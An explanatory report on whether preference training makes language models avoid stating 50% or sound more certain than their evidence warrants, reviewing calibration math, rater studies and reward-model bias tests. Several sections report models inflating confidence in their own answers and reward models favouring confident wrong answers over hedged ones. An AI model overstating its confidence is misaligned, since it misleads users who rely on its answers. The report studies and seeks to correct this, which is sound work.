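# Do preference-trained language models avoid expressing maximal uncertainty?

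## What would it mean for a language model to express maximal uncertainty?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train the network further on human judgements. In this step, called preference training, people pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

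If people dislike answers such as "I don't know" or "it's fifty-fifty", a model trained on their preferences may learn to avoid such answers even when the question is wide open. *The Polite Liar* (2025) states without qualification that raters penalise admitted uncertainty, that the reward models standing in for raters during training learn to do the same, and that "models that confidently assert receive higher rewards than those that express doubt." Testing this claim requires care because "uncertain" can mean several things, and only some of them call for an answer of 50%.

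### Where uncertainty peaks

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. For a proposition that is true with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the answer is certain, and it peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. The peak is maximal uncertainty for a yes-or-no proposition, because neither answer is favoured. Entropy falls slowly near the peak. It is 0.97 bits at a probability of 60%, 0.88 at 70% and 0.47 at 90%. So a model that writes 60% where 50% is right has barely misstated the amount of uncertainty, though a reader may well think it leans towards one answer.

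With k options, the entropy is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all of them, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. It reaches its maximum of log₂ k bits when every option has probability 1/k. For four options, the maximum is 2 bits.

### A number for the event, a number for the answer

A stated probability is the chance a model gives that something will happen or is true, such as a bill passing by June. A stated confidence is the chance it gives that its own answer is correct, such as its answer to who designed a certain bridge. The usual prompt for stated confidence requests a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is right, as in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025).

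Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, spread credence (degree of belief) over all the different answers a question could have, counting paraphrases as one answer, so that the credences sum to 1. A rational answerer gives the answer with the largest credence, and that credence is its confidence. If all k possible answers seem equally likely, its confidence is 1/k. Complete ignorance therefore means 50% confidence on a yes-or-no question, 25% on a four-choice question, and close to zero on an open question where thousands of names or dates might be the answer.

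On a yes-or-no question, the lowest coherent confidence in an answer is 50%, because anyone only 40% sure of "yes" should have answered "no". On a four-choice question, 50% does not indicate ignorance, because it gives one option as much weight as the other three combined. A model that never writes 50% is making a mistake only if some of the cases it faced warranted 50%.

The response scale matters too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models rated their confidence in their answers to four-choice questions using ten verbal classes, including "Less than even" for 0.4 to 0.5 and "Better than even" for 0.5 to 0.6. No class represents exactly even chances. This does little harm on four-choice questions, where a model with no idea of the answer should report 25%. If the same scale were used for yes-or-no questions, no model could report 50%, however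 it had been trained.

A model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question with a candidate answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The two conditions differed only in whether the answer appeared in the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. When the models replied with a percentage, it was about 18 points higher on average if the answer appeared as their own. A result about stated confidence therefore does not carry over to stated probability without further evidence, because a model could inflate its stated confidence without inflating the probabilities it states.

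Stated confidences in competing answers also fail to sum to 1, as probabilities should. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model 1,500 factual questions, sampled sixteen responses to each, and asked the model for its confidence in every response. When they summed the confidences across the different answers to each question, the total missed 1 by about 5 on average. The model was giving several incompatible answers to the same question and stating near-certainty in each. If it had divided its confidence among those answers, many of the numbers would have been low.

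The philosophical literature distinguishes a belief from its elicitation, so a model's stated probability may not measure what the model believes. The best evidence that stated probabilities are informative comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which inferred a hidden "belief" for each case from many of a model's responses, then checked how much of the belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The stated probability recovered over 90% for the best models but much less for weak ones. So if a capable model avoided saying 50%, we would lose real information about its uncertainty.

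### The same 50% on different evidence

The natural probability of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin with an unknown bias that could run either way, but the evidence behind the two numbers is very different. After one head, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin. If every bias of the second coin was equally likely at the start, one head raises that probability to 2/3, and ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12.

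The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the weight of evidence, which is how much there is, from its balance, which is the direction it points. Evidence can be balanced because there is hardly any, or because there is plenty and it conflicts. Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem illustrates that people care about the difference. The urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, yet would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. Some philosophers conclude that thin evidence calls for a range of probabilities (here, 0 to 2/3 for blue) and that a single number is more precise than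 the evidence justifies. A language model cannot express that range if the prompt demands one number.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, draws a related distinction between data uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity that cannot be resolved, and model uncertainty, which more training data could usually reduce. In the fair coin example, all the uncertainty is data uncertainty.

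A model can state a probability of 50% without hedging. "The chance is 50%, because the coin is fair" is a plain, well-informed statement, while "I really don't know, maybe 50%" is a hedge. Raters who mark down the hedge won't necessarily mark down the plain statement, so a model trained on their preferences could in principle stop hedging and still answer 50% when that is the right probability.

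### How the training works

Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model to reproduce good responses to example prompts. Neither stage involves comparisons between answers, but both can shape how a model expresses doubt. In three of the four fine-tuning datasets that Ulmer and colleagues examined, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore does not isolate the effect of preference training.

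The stage after that is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score R(x, y). Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

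L = −E[ log σ( R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) ) ], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores and has no term for truth. Suppose two kinds of answer differ only in that one includes a hedge, and raters choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.6, which means the unhedged answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

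An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The optimal solution under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(R/β), up to a constant, where R is the response's score. This can greatly amplify a mild preference. With β = 0.1, a score lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the plain answer over the hedged one by about 58. A model that originally wrote the two equally often would then write the plain one about 98% of the time, although raters preferred it only six times in ten. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and other features of the answers matter too, so this calculation illustrates a possible effect and is not a prediction about any particular chatbot.

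Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same pairwise loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. A response's score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the model before DPO. In theory, the optimum is the same as with a reward model, so a bias in the comparisons can also affect a model trained with DPO.

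Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as the results of mathematics problems. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual reward, in which a program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" gets 0, just as a mistake does, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The confidence a model states with its answer does not affect the reward. This reward scheme discourages abstention (declining to answer) even though it involves no human preferences. The developers of frontier reasoning models do not document their reward functions, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which training stage produced a habit in a finished model.

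### When is a stated number right?

A single 50% estimate cannot be right or wrong, so the usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, predictions made with confidence p should be correct with probability p.

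Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one figure. An evaluator sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Say a model states 90% on 60 questions and gets 75% of them right, then states 60% on another 40 and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

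A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its stated confidence doesn't indicate which answers are correct. Matta and colleagues point out that a model which always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, though it gives easy and hard questions the same confidence. Similarly, a model that assigns 50% to every proposition in a set where half are true has zero calibration error. Calibration error alone can therefore make a model that stays near 50% look better than it is.

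The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, which is worse than the 0.09 average of a forecaster who says 90% or 10% and is right nine times in ten in each case.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability p and report q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)², and otherwise the score is q². The expected score is

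p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (q − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. For someone who believes 50%, reporting 50% gives an expected score of 0.25, reporting 60% gives 0.26, and reporting 90% gives 0.41. A scoring rule of this kind therefore penalizes gross exaggeration far more than a shift from 50% to 55%.

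Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, whereas *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as losses. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the absolute rather than squared difference between report and outcome, a forecaster whose belief is anything other than 50% does best by reporting 0% or 100%. One who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

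Unlike the Brier score, a reward learned from preferences isn't guaranteed to be best in expectation when the model reports the true probability. The reward model scores a response to a question, and for a forecast about next year, the outcome is available to neither the reward model nor the raters. If writing q on a given question earns reward r(q), the expected reward is r(q) whatever the true probability, so the number that earns the most reward is the q at which r peaks. Raters would presumably reward "50%" for a coin toss and mark it down for tomorrow's sunrise, and where they check facts, their choices favour correct answers. But r still peaks at the number raters find plausible or pleasing, and nothing in the training corrects this when their sense of plausibility is wrong.

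### Three links, three patterns

Preference training may leave expressions of maximal uncertainty intact even without a guarantee that it will. It drives them out only if raters mark down hedged answers of otherwise equal quality, reward models learn that preference, and the trained language models follow the reward. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for all three conditions and traced models' overconfident wording to raters' bias against uncertain language.

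Zhou and colleagues studied phrases, though, and their findings may not apply to numbers. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood the word "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Leng and colleagues note that the datasets behind reward models generally contain no requests for a confidence score and no answers that state one. A reward model that scores an answer containing "Confidence: 5 out of 10" is therefore extrapolating from other material, which may be the dislike of hedges or something else.

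If the dislike does affect the probabilities a model states, it could leave a gap at 50% or raise stated confidence across the scale. With a gap, the model states 50% less often than the number of evenly balanced cases warrants, giving 45% or 55% instead, for example, while its other probabilities stay sound. A general upward shift may also make 50% rare on yes-or-no questions, but only because stated confidence has risen everywhere. On four-choice questions, the shift can even create new statements of 50% by raising the probability of answers that deserved 35%. Hedging toward 50% is the opposite fault, in which the model states probabilities closer to the middle than its evidence warrants and may state 50% itself too often.

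Invented figures for a yes-or-no question show how differently the three would look:

| Warranted confidence | Gap at 50% | General shift upward | Hedging toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 70% |

Describing a shift as "upward" makes sense only for stated confidence. A stated probability of 10% that a bill passes conveys as much certainty as one of 90%, so for events the equivalent shift is away from 50% in either direction.

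The literal claim that models avoid 50% predicts the gap. The looser claim that preference training makes models sound too sure predicts the upward shift, and doesn't require models to avoid 50% in particular. Hedging toward 50% would be evidence against both claims, at least for the kind of task where it appears. A model could show one pattern when it rates its own answers and another when it forecasts events, so evidence from one task is not enough to draw a conclusion about the other.

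## Do human raters mark down uncertain answers?

If preference training teaches chatbots to avoid uncertainty because raters dislike it, the raters' choices should show that dislike. Zhou and colleagues looked for it in preference datasets, and also examined a reward model and how models worded their answers before and after RLHF. All their results fit the claim, but the evidence about raters is the weakest. The raters' preference against uncertain answers is small, and something other than a dislike of uncertainty could explain it.

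### From raters' choices to chatbots' wording

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions to collect phrases that express certainty or doubt. They used 49 prompts, most of which included a request for such phrases. From the answers they collected 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure" and "it could be", and 76 expressions of certainty, such as "I am confident" and "undoubtedly". Without such a request, the chatbots nearly always gave plain statements, which the researchers defined as answers with neither a hedge nor an expression of certainty.

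Zhou and colleagues then searched for these hedges and expressions of certainty in the chosen and rejected responses of four preference datasets, which the developers of OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had used to train a reward model. Both kinds of phrase were more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. In head-to-head comparisons, plain texts beat texts with expressions of certainty 9% more often, and hedged texts did 9% worse than plain ones and 8% worse than confident ones. They concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

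The reward model showed much larger differences. Zhou and colleagues gave it 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, with answers built from 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored far above expressions of certainty, and hedges scored lowest.

The last step was to compare models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than it hedged. The LLaMA-2 chat models differed from their base models in the same way, though that comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF.

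In a separate experiment on how users interpret the phrases, 25 participants in the United States each saw 106 questions about obscure capitals, along with the opening words of an imaginary AI's answer. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on plain statements almost as often as on confident ones.

| | Plain statement | Expression of certainty | Hedge |
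|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen texts containing it | n/a | 2.72% | 4.47% |
| Share of rejected texts containing it | n/a | 2.95% | 5.02% |
| Average reward model score | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |
| How often users relied on it | 86% | 89% | 10% |

Reliance varied widely around these averages, depending on the phrase. Participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, on "It is probable it's" 24% and on "I think it's" 44%. A model that stopped using hedges could no longer express these different degrees of uncertainty, and its users would treat most of its guesses as confident answers.

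Zhou and colleagues also had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with Marvin, with feedback after each. Players earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% afterwards, even though Marvin's wording was reliable again. When Marvin instead hedged needlessly five times, players made the right decision 66% of the time at first but 98% afterwards.

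Users relied on expressions of certainty slightly more than on plain statements, yet the reward model scored them more than three points lower. People may discount a speaker's personal assurance, as the title of *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) suggests, but the datasets show no dislike that strong. The reward model also scored certainty 2.67 points above hedging, which under the pairwise loss implies that raters would choose the confident text about 94% of the time, but their actual preference was slight. The reward model was probably extrapolating from very different material to these short answers, so its scores are poor evidence of what raters want. Tests of other reward models provide more evidence on how reward scores relate to raters' preferences.

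### Would an indifferent rater produce the same gap?

Each comparison contributes one chosen text and one rejected text, so the percentages in the table imply that hedged texts won about 47% of their comparisons (4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02) = 0.47). Texts with expressions of certainty won about 48%. If raters ignored both kinds of wording, both figures would be 50%.

A small preference can still have a large effect after training. If the 9% is a difference in percentage points, raters chose plain texts over hedged ones about 54.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of log(54.5/45.5), or 0.18. At the theoretical optimum with β = 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about six. A stronger objection than the gap's small size is that raters might have preferred the plain texts for reasons other than disliking uncertainty.

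Hedged answers are often worse. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice test, 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were correct, against 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who knew the facts and ignored tone, given one answer of each kind to the same question, would pick the correct one if only one was correct and otherwise toss a coin. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, the probability that only the confident one is correct is 0.53 × 0.68 = 0.36, and the probability that only the hedged one is correct is 0.32 × 0.47 = 0.15. The rater would then choose the confident answer about 60% of the time, which is a bigger advantage than confident answers have in the datasets. A difference in accuracy could therefore account for the whole gap, although the 60% is not an estimate of what should happen in the datasets, because they also contain other kinds of text, including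 summaries.

The list of hedges also includes "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". These phrases often replace an answer, so a rater who rejects them may simply want the question answered.

The labels in one of the four datasets, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", may not come from people. The name suggests that models wrote the responses, so "chosen" may record which model wrote a text rather than which text a person preferred. Zhou and colleagues combined all four datasets and treated them as human judgements, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from this one.

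Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often choose without a real preference, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Random choices pull every preference rate toward 50%, so careful raters may dislike hedges more than the combined figures show. Alternatively, raters in a hurry may be reacting to surface wording without any opinion about uncertainty.

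None of these explanations makes the gap harmless, because the training loss depends only on which text won. Suppose hedged answers lose purely because they contain more mistakes. A reward model that cannot check facts may still learn that hedged answers tend to lose, and then penalise even warranted hedges. The language model would then learn to sound sure even though the raters were fair.

Testing whether raters dislike uncertainty itself requires pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, with the same claims, similar length and a random order, and the pairs should include both right and wrong answers. A rater who values honesty should prefer the unhedged version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, while a rater who dislikes uncertainty in general would prefer the unhedged version of both. Testing the claim about 50% would require pairs with numbers in them, such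 as "50%" against "80%" for an event that, on the evidence, is as likely to happen as not.

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to such a test by deliberately varying tone. They told five language models to write "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", told them to write authoritatively, or gave them no instruction about tone. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the text was. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

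Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in text with no instruction about tone, although the researchers themselves found fewer in the cautious text. Quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68).

That correlation cannot show which caused which, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, because good answers may sound more assertive. Besides changing the tone, the instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter. When a user requested a recipe for sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin, which a rater has good reason to mark down. The error counts are more convincing than the quality scores because they exclude refusals and compare the crowdworkers'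 judgments with a careful check of the same kind of text.

Earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. This may be partly because refusals are easier to spot. Agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Under raters like these, a model would often do better to guess than to decline by saying "I don't know", because raters are more likely to miss a wrong guess than a refusal.

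Research on human advisers supports this reading. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, confident advisers who turned out to be wrong received low credibility ratings. But when feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, people trusted the confident adviser, and they were less likely to check confident advice. Raters who compare long answers on unfamiliar topics are often in the same position, because checking takes time and nobody tells them later which answer was right.

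### Disliking self-doubt, or disliking uncertain advice

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) is the closest psychological evidence on how people judge stated probabilities. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought that adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions.

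Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", in which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy. If raters do the same, they will reward a model for moving its probabilities away from 50% and mistake a series of honest forecasts near 50% for ignorance.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated advisers' doubt about themselves from uncertainty in the advice, which earlier research had combined. For example, "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" expresses self-doubt, while "The home team has a 60% chance of winning" gives uncertain advice without it. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast uncertain events, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

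Participants rated advisers who were "not sure" below confident ones, but they did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, is that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested advice that came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. In all but one of their studies, the interval made people more inclined to adopt the adviser's forecast over their own, though not always by a statistically significant margin.

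These results and Price and Stone's can both be true, because Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with flat predictions, while Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones. Someone could find "60%" more sensible than "they will win" and still be more impressed by an adviser who says "90%".

This distinction affects what Zhou and colleagues' data can support, because most of the common hedges on their list, such as "I'm not sure" and "I am unsure", express self-doubt. Gaertig and Simmons also found that people dislike self-doubt. But a model can stop using these hedges and still state moderate probabilities, so that dislike alone need not create a gap at 50%.

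It is less clear whether people's tolerance for probabilities extends to 50%. An adviser who says 50%, unlike one who says 60%, gives the client no indication of which way to bet, so a client who wanted a recommendation may treat the number as a refusal. Giving a plain reason for the number, such as tied polls, would probably help.

Raters also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. A developer could therefore get different preference data on the same answers by recruiting different raters, or by giving the same raters more time to think.

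### What hedges do to acceptance

A recent experiment with AI messages comes close to the clean comparison, though it measured acceptance rather than preference. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recorded dialogues in which a person tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place but cannot see the AI's board. The 210 participants read dialogues from the person's position, estimated how likely it was that the AI had picked the intended piece, and chose whether to accept the move, undo it or follow up with the AI. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

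With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so the messages did not help them tell the two apart. A second group saw the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece, and accepted 57% of wrong moves. A third group saw those descriptions with a hedge added to about half of the wrong moves, which the researchers could pick out because they knew the correct answers. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%.

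Deployed models don't have a list of their own mistakes, so Poelitz and colleagues also tried hedges that a model could place itself. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge wherever the entropy of those probabilities passed a threshold. This method hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones.

| Moves that received a hedge | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
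|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves, picked by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong moves, picked from the model's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right moves, picked from the model's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The second drop was not statistically significant, and the third is descriptive and based on only 13 moves. Still, participants appear to have trusted the hedge whether the move was right or wrong. Their estimates of the chance that a move was right fell by 17 points when the researchers had hedged a wrong move, and by 23 points when a right move was hedged because of the model's uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which answers opening with "I'm not sure" made users less confident and less likely to accept the answer.

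People may accept hedged answers less often without disliking them. Someone who double-checks a hedged answer is using the hedge as intended, and may be grateful for it. In preference training, however, lower acceptance is hard to distinguish from dislike. A rater who can't check an answer may take a hedge as a sign of error and choose the other answer. This is a sensible way to judge a single pair, because hedged answers do contain more mistakes on average. But repeated over many thousands of pairs, it teaches the model to leave out hedges without correcting the mistakes.

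Speakers of other languages face this risk too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extended research on these phrases to several languages. Local crowdworkers supplied expressions of certainty and doubt, and three annotators per language judged how certain the models' answers sounded.

### What developers ask for

The leading developers say publicly that they want their models to express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from mistakes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version, so users or developers can override it. The rules against lying and flattery rank one level higher. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that the Model Spec is still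 the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model, sets high standards of honesty. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the components of that honesty. hugobowne's summary, *Claude's Constitution*, adds that Claude should be free of "epistemic cowardice", meaning staying vague to avoid taking a position. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

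Calibration rules out false confidence, and the objection to epistemic cowardice rules out vague answers from a model that has a view. A reasoned 50% on an evenly balanced question is consistent with both principles. But a rater who reads quickly may mistake it for evasion, particularly if the answer gives no reason for the number.

Written principles affect preference training only if the people or models that judge the answers apply them. Hosking and colleagues let their quality raters use whatever criteria they thought important, and refusals lowered the scores they gave far more than factual errors did. Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to recognise a bias against uncertainty and adding more varied expressions of confidence to the datasets. They are more cautious about swapping the labels on existing pairs, which could introduce new biases. Instructions are also limited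 by what raters know, because a rater told to prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer must first be able to tell that the answer is wrong.

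## Do reward models favour confident wording, and can that be corrected?

A bias in a reward model's scores directly affects the language model, even if the raters are only slightly biased. In the earlier test on capital cities, hedged answers received negative scores, which Ulmer and colleagues take as a sign that the preference data are biased against uncertainty. Newer tests cover more reward models, and some express confidence in numbers instead of phrases. They find the same preference for confidence, and it is often strong. Several corrections weaken this preference, but none specifically rewards a model for writing 50% when 50% is right.

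### The same answer with a high or a low score

Leng and colleagues started from RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to rate confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness" from 0 to 10, then appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores ran from 0 to 3. They compared the reward models' choices in four conditions:

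| Condition | The two responses | What the reward models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | Chosen against rejected | Usually the chosen response |
| Scores reversed | Chosen with a low score against rejected with a high score | The rejected response much more often than before |
| Chosen response only | The same response with a high and a low score | The high score |
| Rejected response only | The same response with a high and a low score | The high score |

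The main results come from ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and from a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which rates responses implicitly. Every other reward model the researchers tested also favoured high confidence scores, though to varying degrees. The preference was weaker when they removed the instruction and left only the confidence score at the end of the response.

A high confidence score is appropriate for a good response, so only the rejected responses can show that a reward model is wrong to favour high scores. But a rejected response can still be good, because "rejected" only means that another response was better. One example is a sensible paragraph on how to detail a car, followed by "Confidence: 2". A reward model that gives a higher reward to the same paragraph with "Confidence: 9" is not obviously wrong.

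The test also omits the middle of the scale. A reward model that prefers 9 to 2 might rank 5 between them, above both or below both. The result is therefore consistent with a general upward shift in stated confidence, but it can't show whether there is a gap at 50%. On a yes-or-no question, a lower reward for a score of 2 would even be correct, because confidence in the chosen answer should not fall below 50%.

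### Hedged right answers against plain wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so it is clear which responses deserve confidence. Three of the models were from Skywork's V2 series, one was from AllenAI, and one was an older, weaker model from OpenAssistant. Each response gave an answer either plainly ("The answer is...") or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

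According to Fein and colleagues, an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four possible responses like this:

plain right answer ≥ hedged right answer ≥ hedged wrong answer ≥ plain wrong answer

If the inequalities are strict, this ranking rewards an unsure model for hedging. Suppose hedging lowers the reward for a right answer by *a* points and raises the reward for a wrong one by *b* points. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, hedging raises its average reward when (1 − *p*)*b* > *pa*, which means when *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the model should hedge whenever its answer is more likely wrong than right. If the reward model scores plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, *b* is negative, and hedging lowers the average reward however unsure the model is.

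On average across the four benchmarks, the five reward models preferred the hedged wrong answer to the plain wrong one in only 17% of comparisons. Skywork's larger Llama-based model did so in just 0.7% of comparisons on school mathematics. The one clear exception was AllenAI's model on the PlausibleQA benchmark, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

The bias was strong enough to override correctness. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong answer was stated plainly, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from about 66% to about 44%, which is below the 50% expected from chance. The fall ranged from 9 points for OpenAssistant's model, whose accuracy was already near chance, to 31 points for the smallest Skywork model.

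### Removing the hedging direction

The correction that Fein and colleagues propose changes the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. They ran the model on pairs of responses that differed only in the hedge and recorded the final layer's activations for each. Subtracting the average for plain responses from the average for hedged ones gives a direction in the space of activations. Scaled to length 1, this direction p represents what a hedge typically changes. The correction then replaces every activation h with

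h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p. The last step from activations to score is usually linear, and when it is, the full correction makes the average scores of the hedged and plain responses in those pairs exactly equal. A hedge can still raise or lower an individual response's score, depending on the question and the rest of the answer.

| Average over five reward models and four benchmarks | Before | After |
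|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer preferred to plain wrong answer | 17% | 60% |
| Plain right answer preferred to hedged right answer, when the reward model knows the answer | 92% | 65% |
| Plain right answer preferred to hedged right answer, when it does not | 81% | 40% |
| Loss of accuracy when the right answer is hedged | 22.6 points | −0.4 points |

In the table, a reward model "knows" an answer if it ranks the right answer first when no response contains a hedge. The corrected models tend to prefer plain responses when they know the answer and hedged responses when they don't. This pattern has exceptions, such as Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model on school mathematics, which still preferred the plain version 61% of the time when it didn't know the answer.

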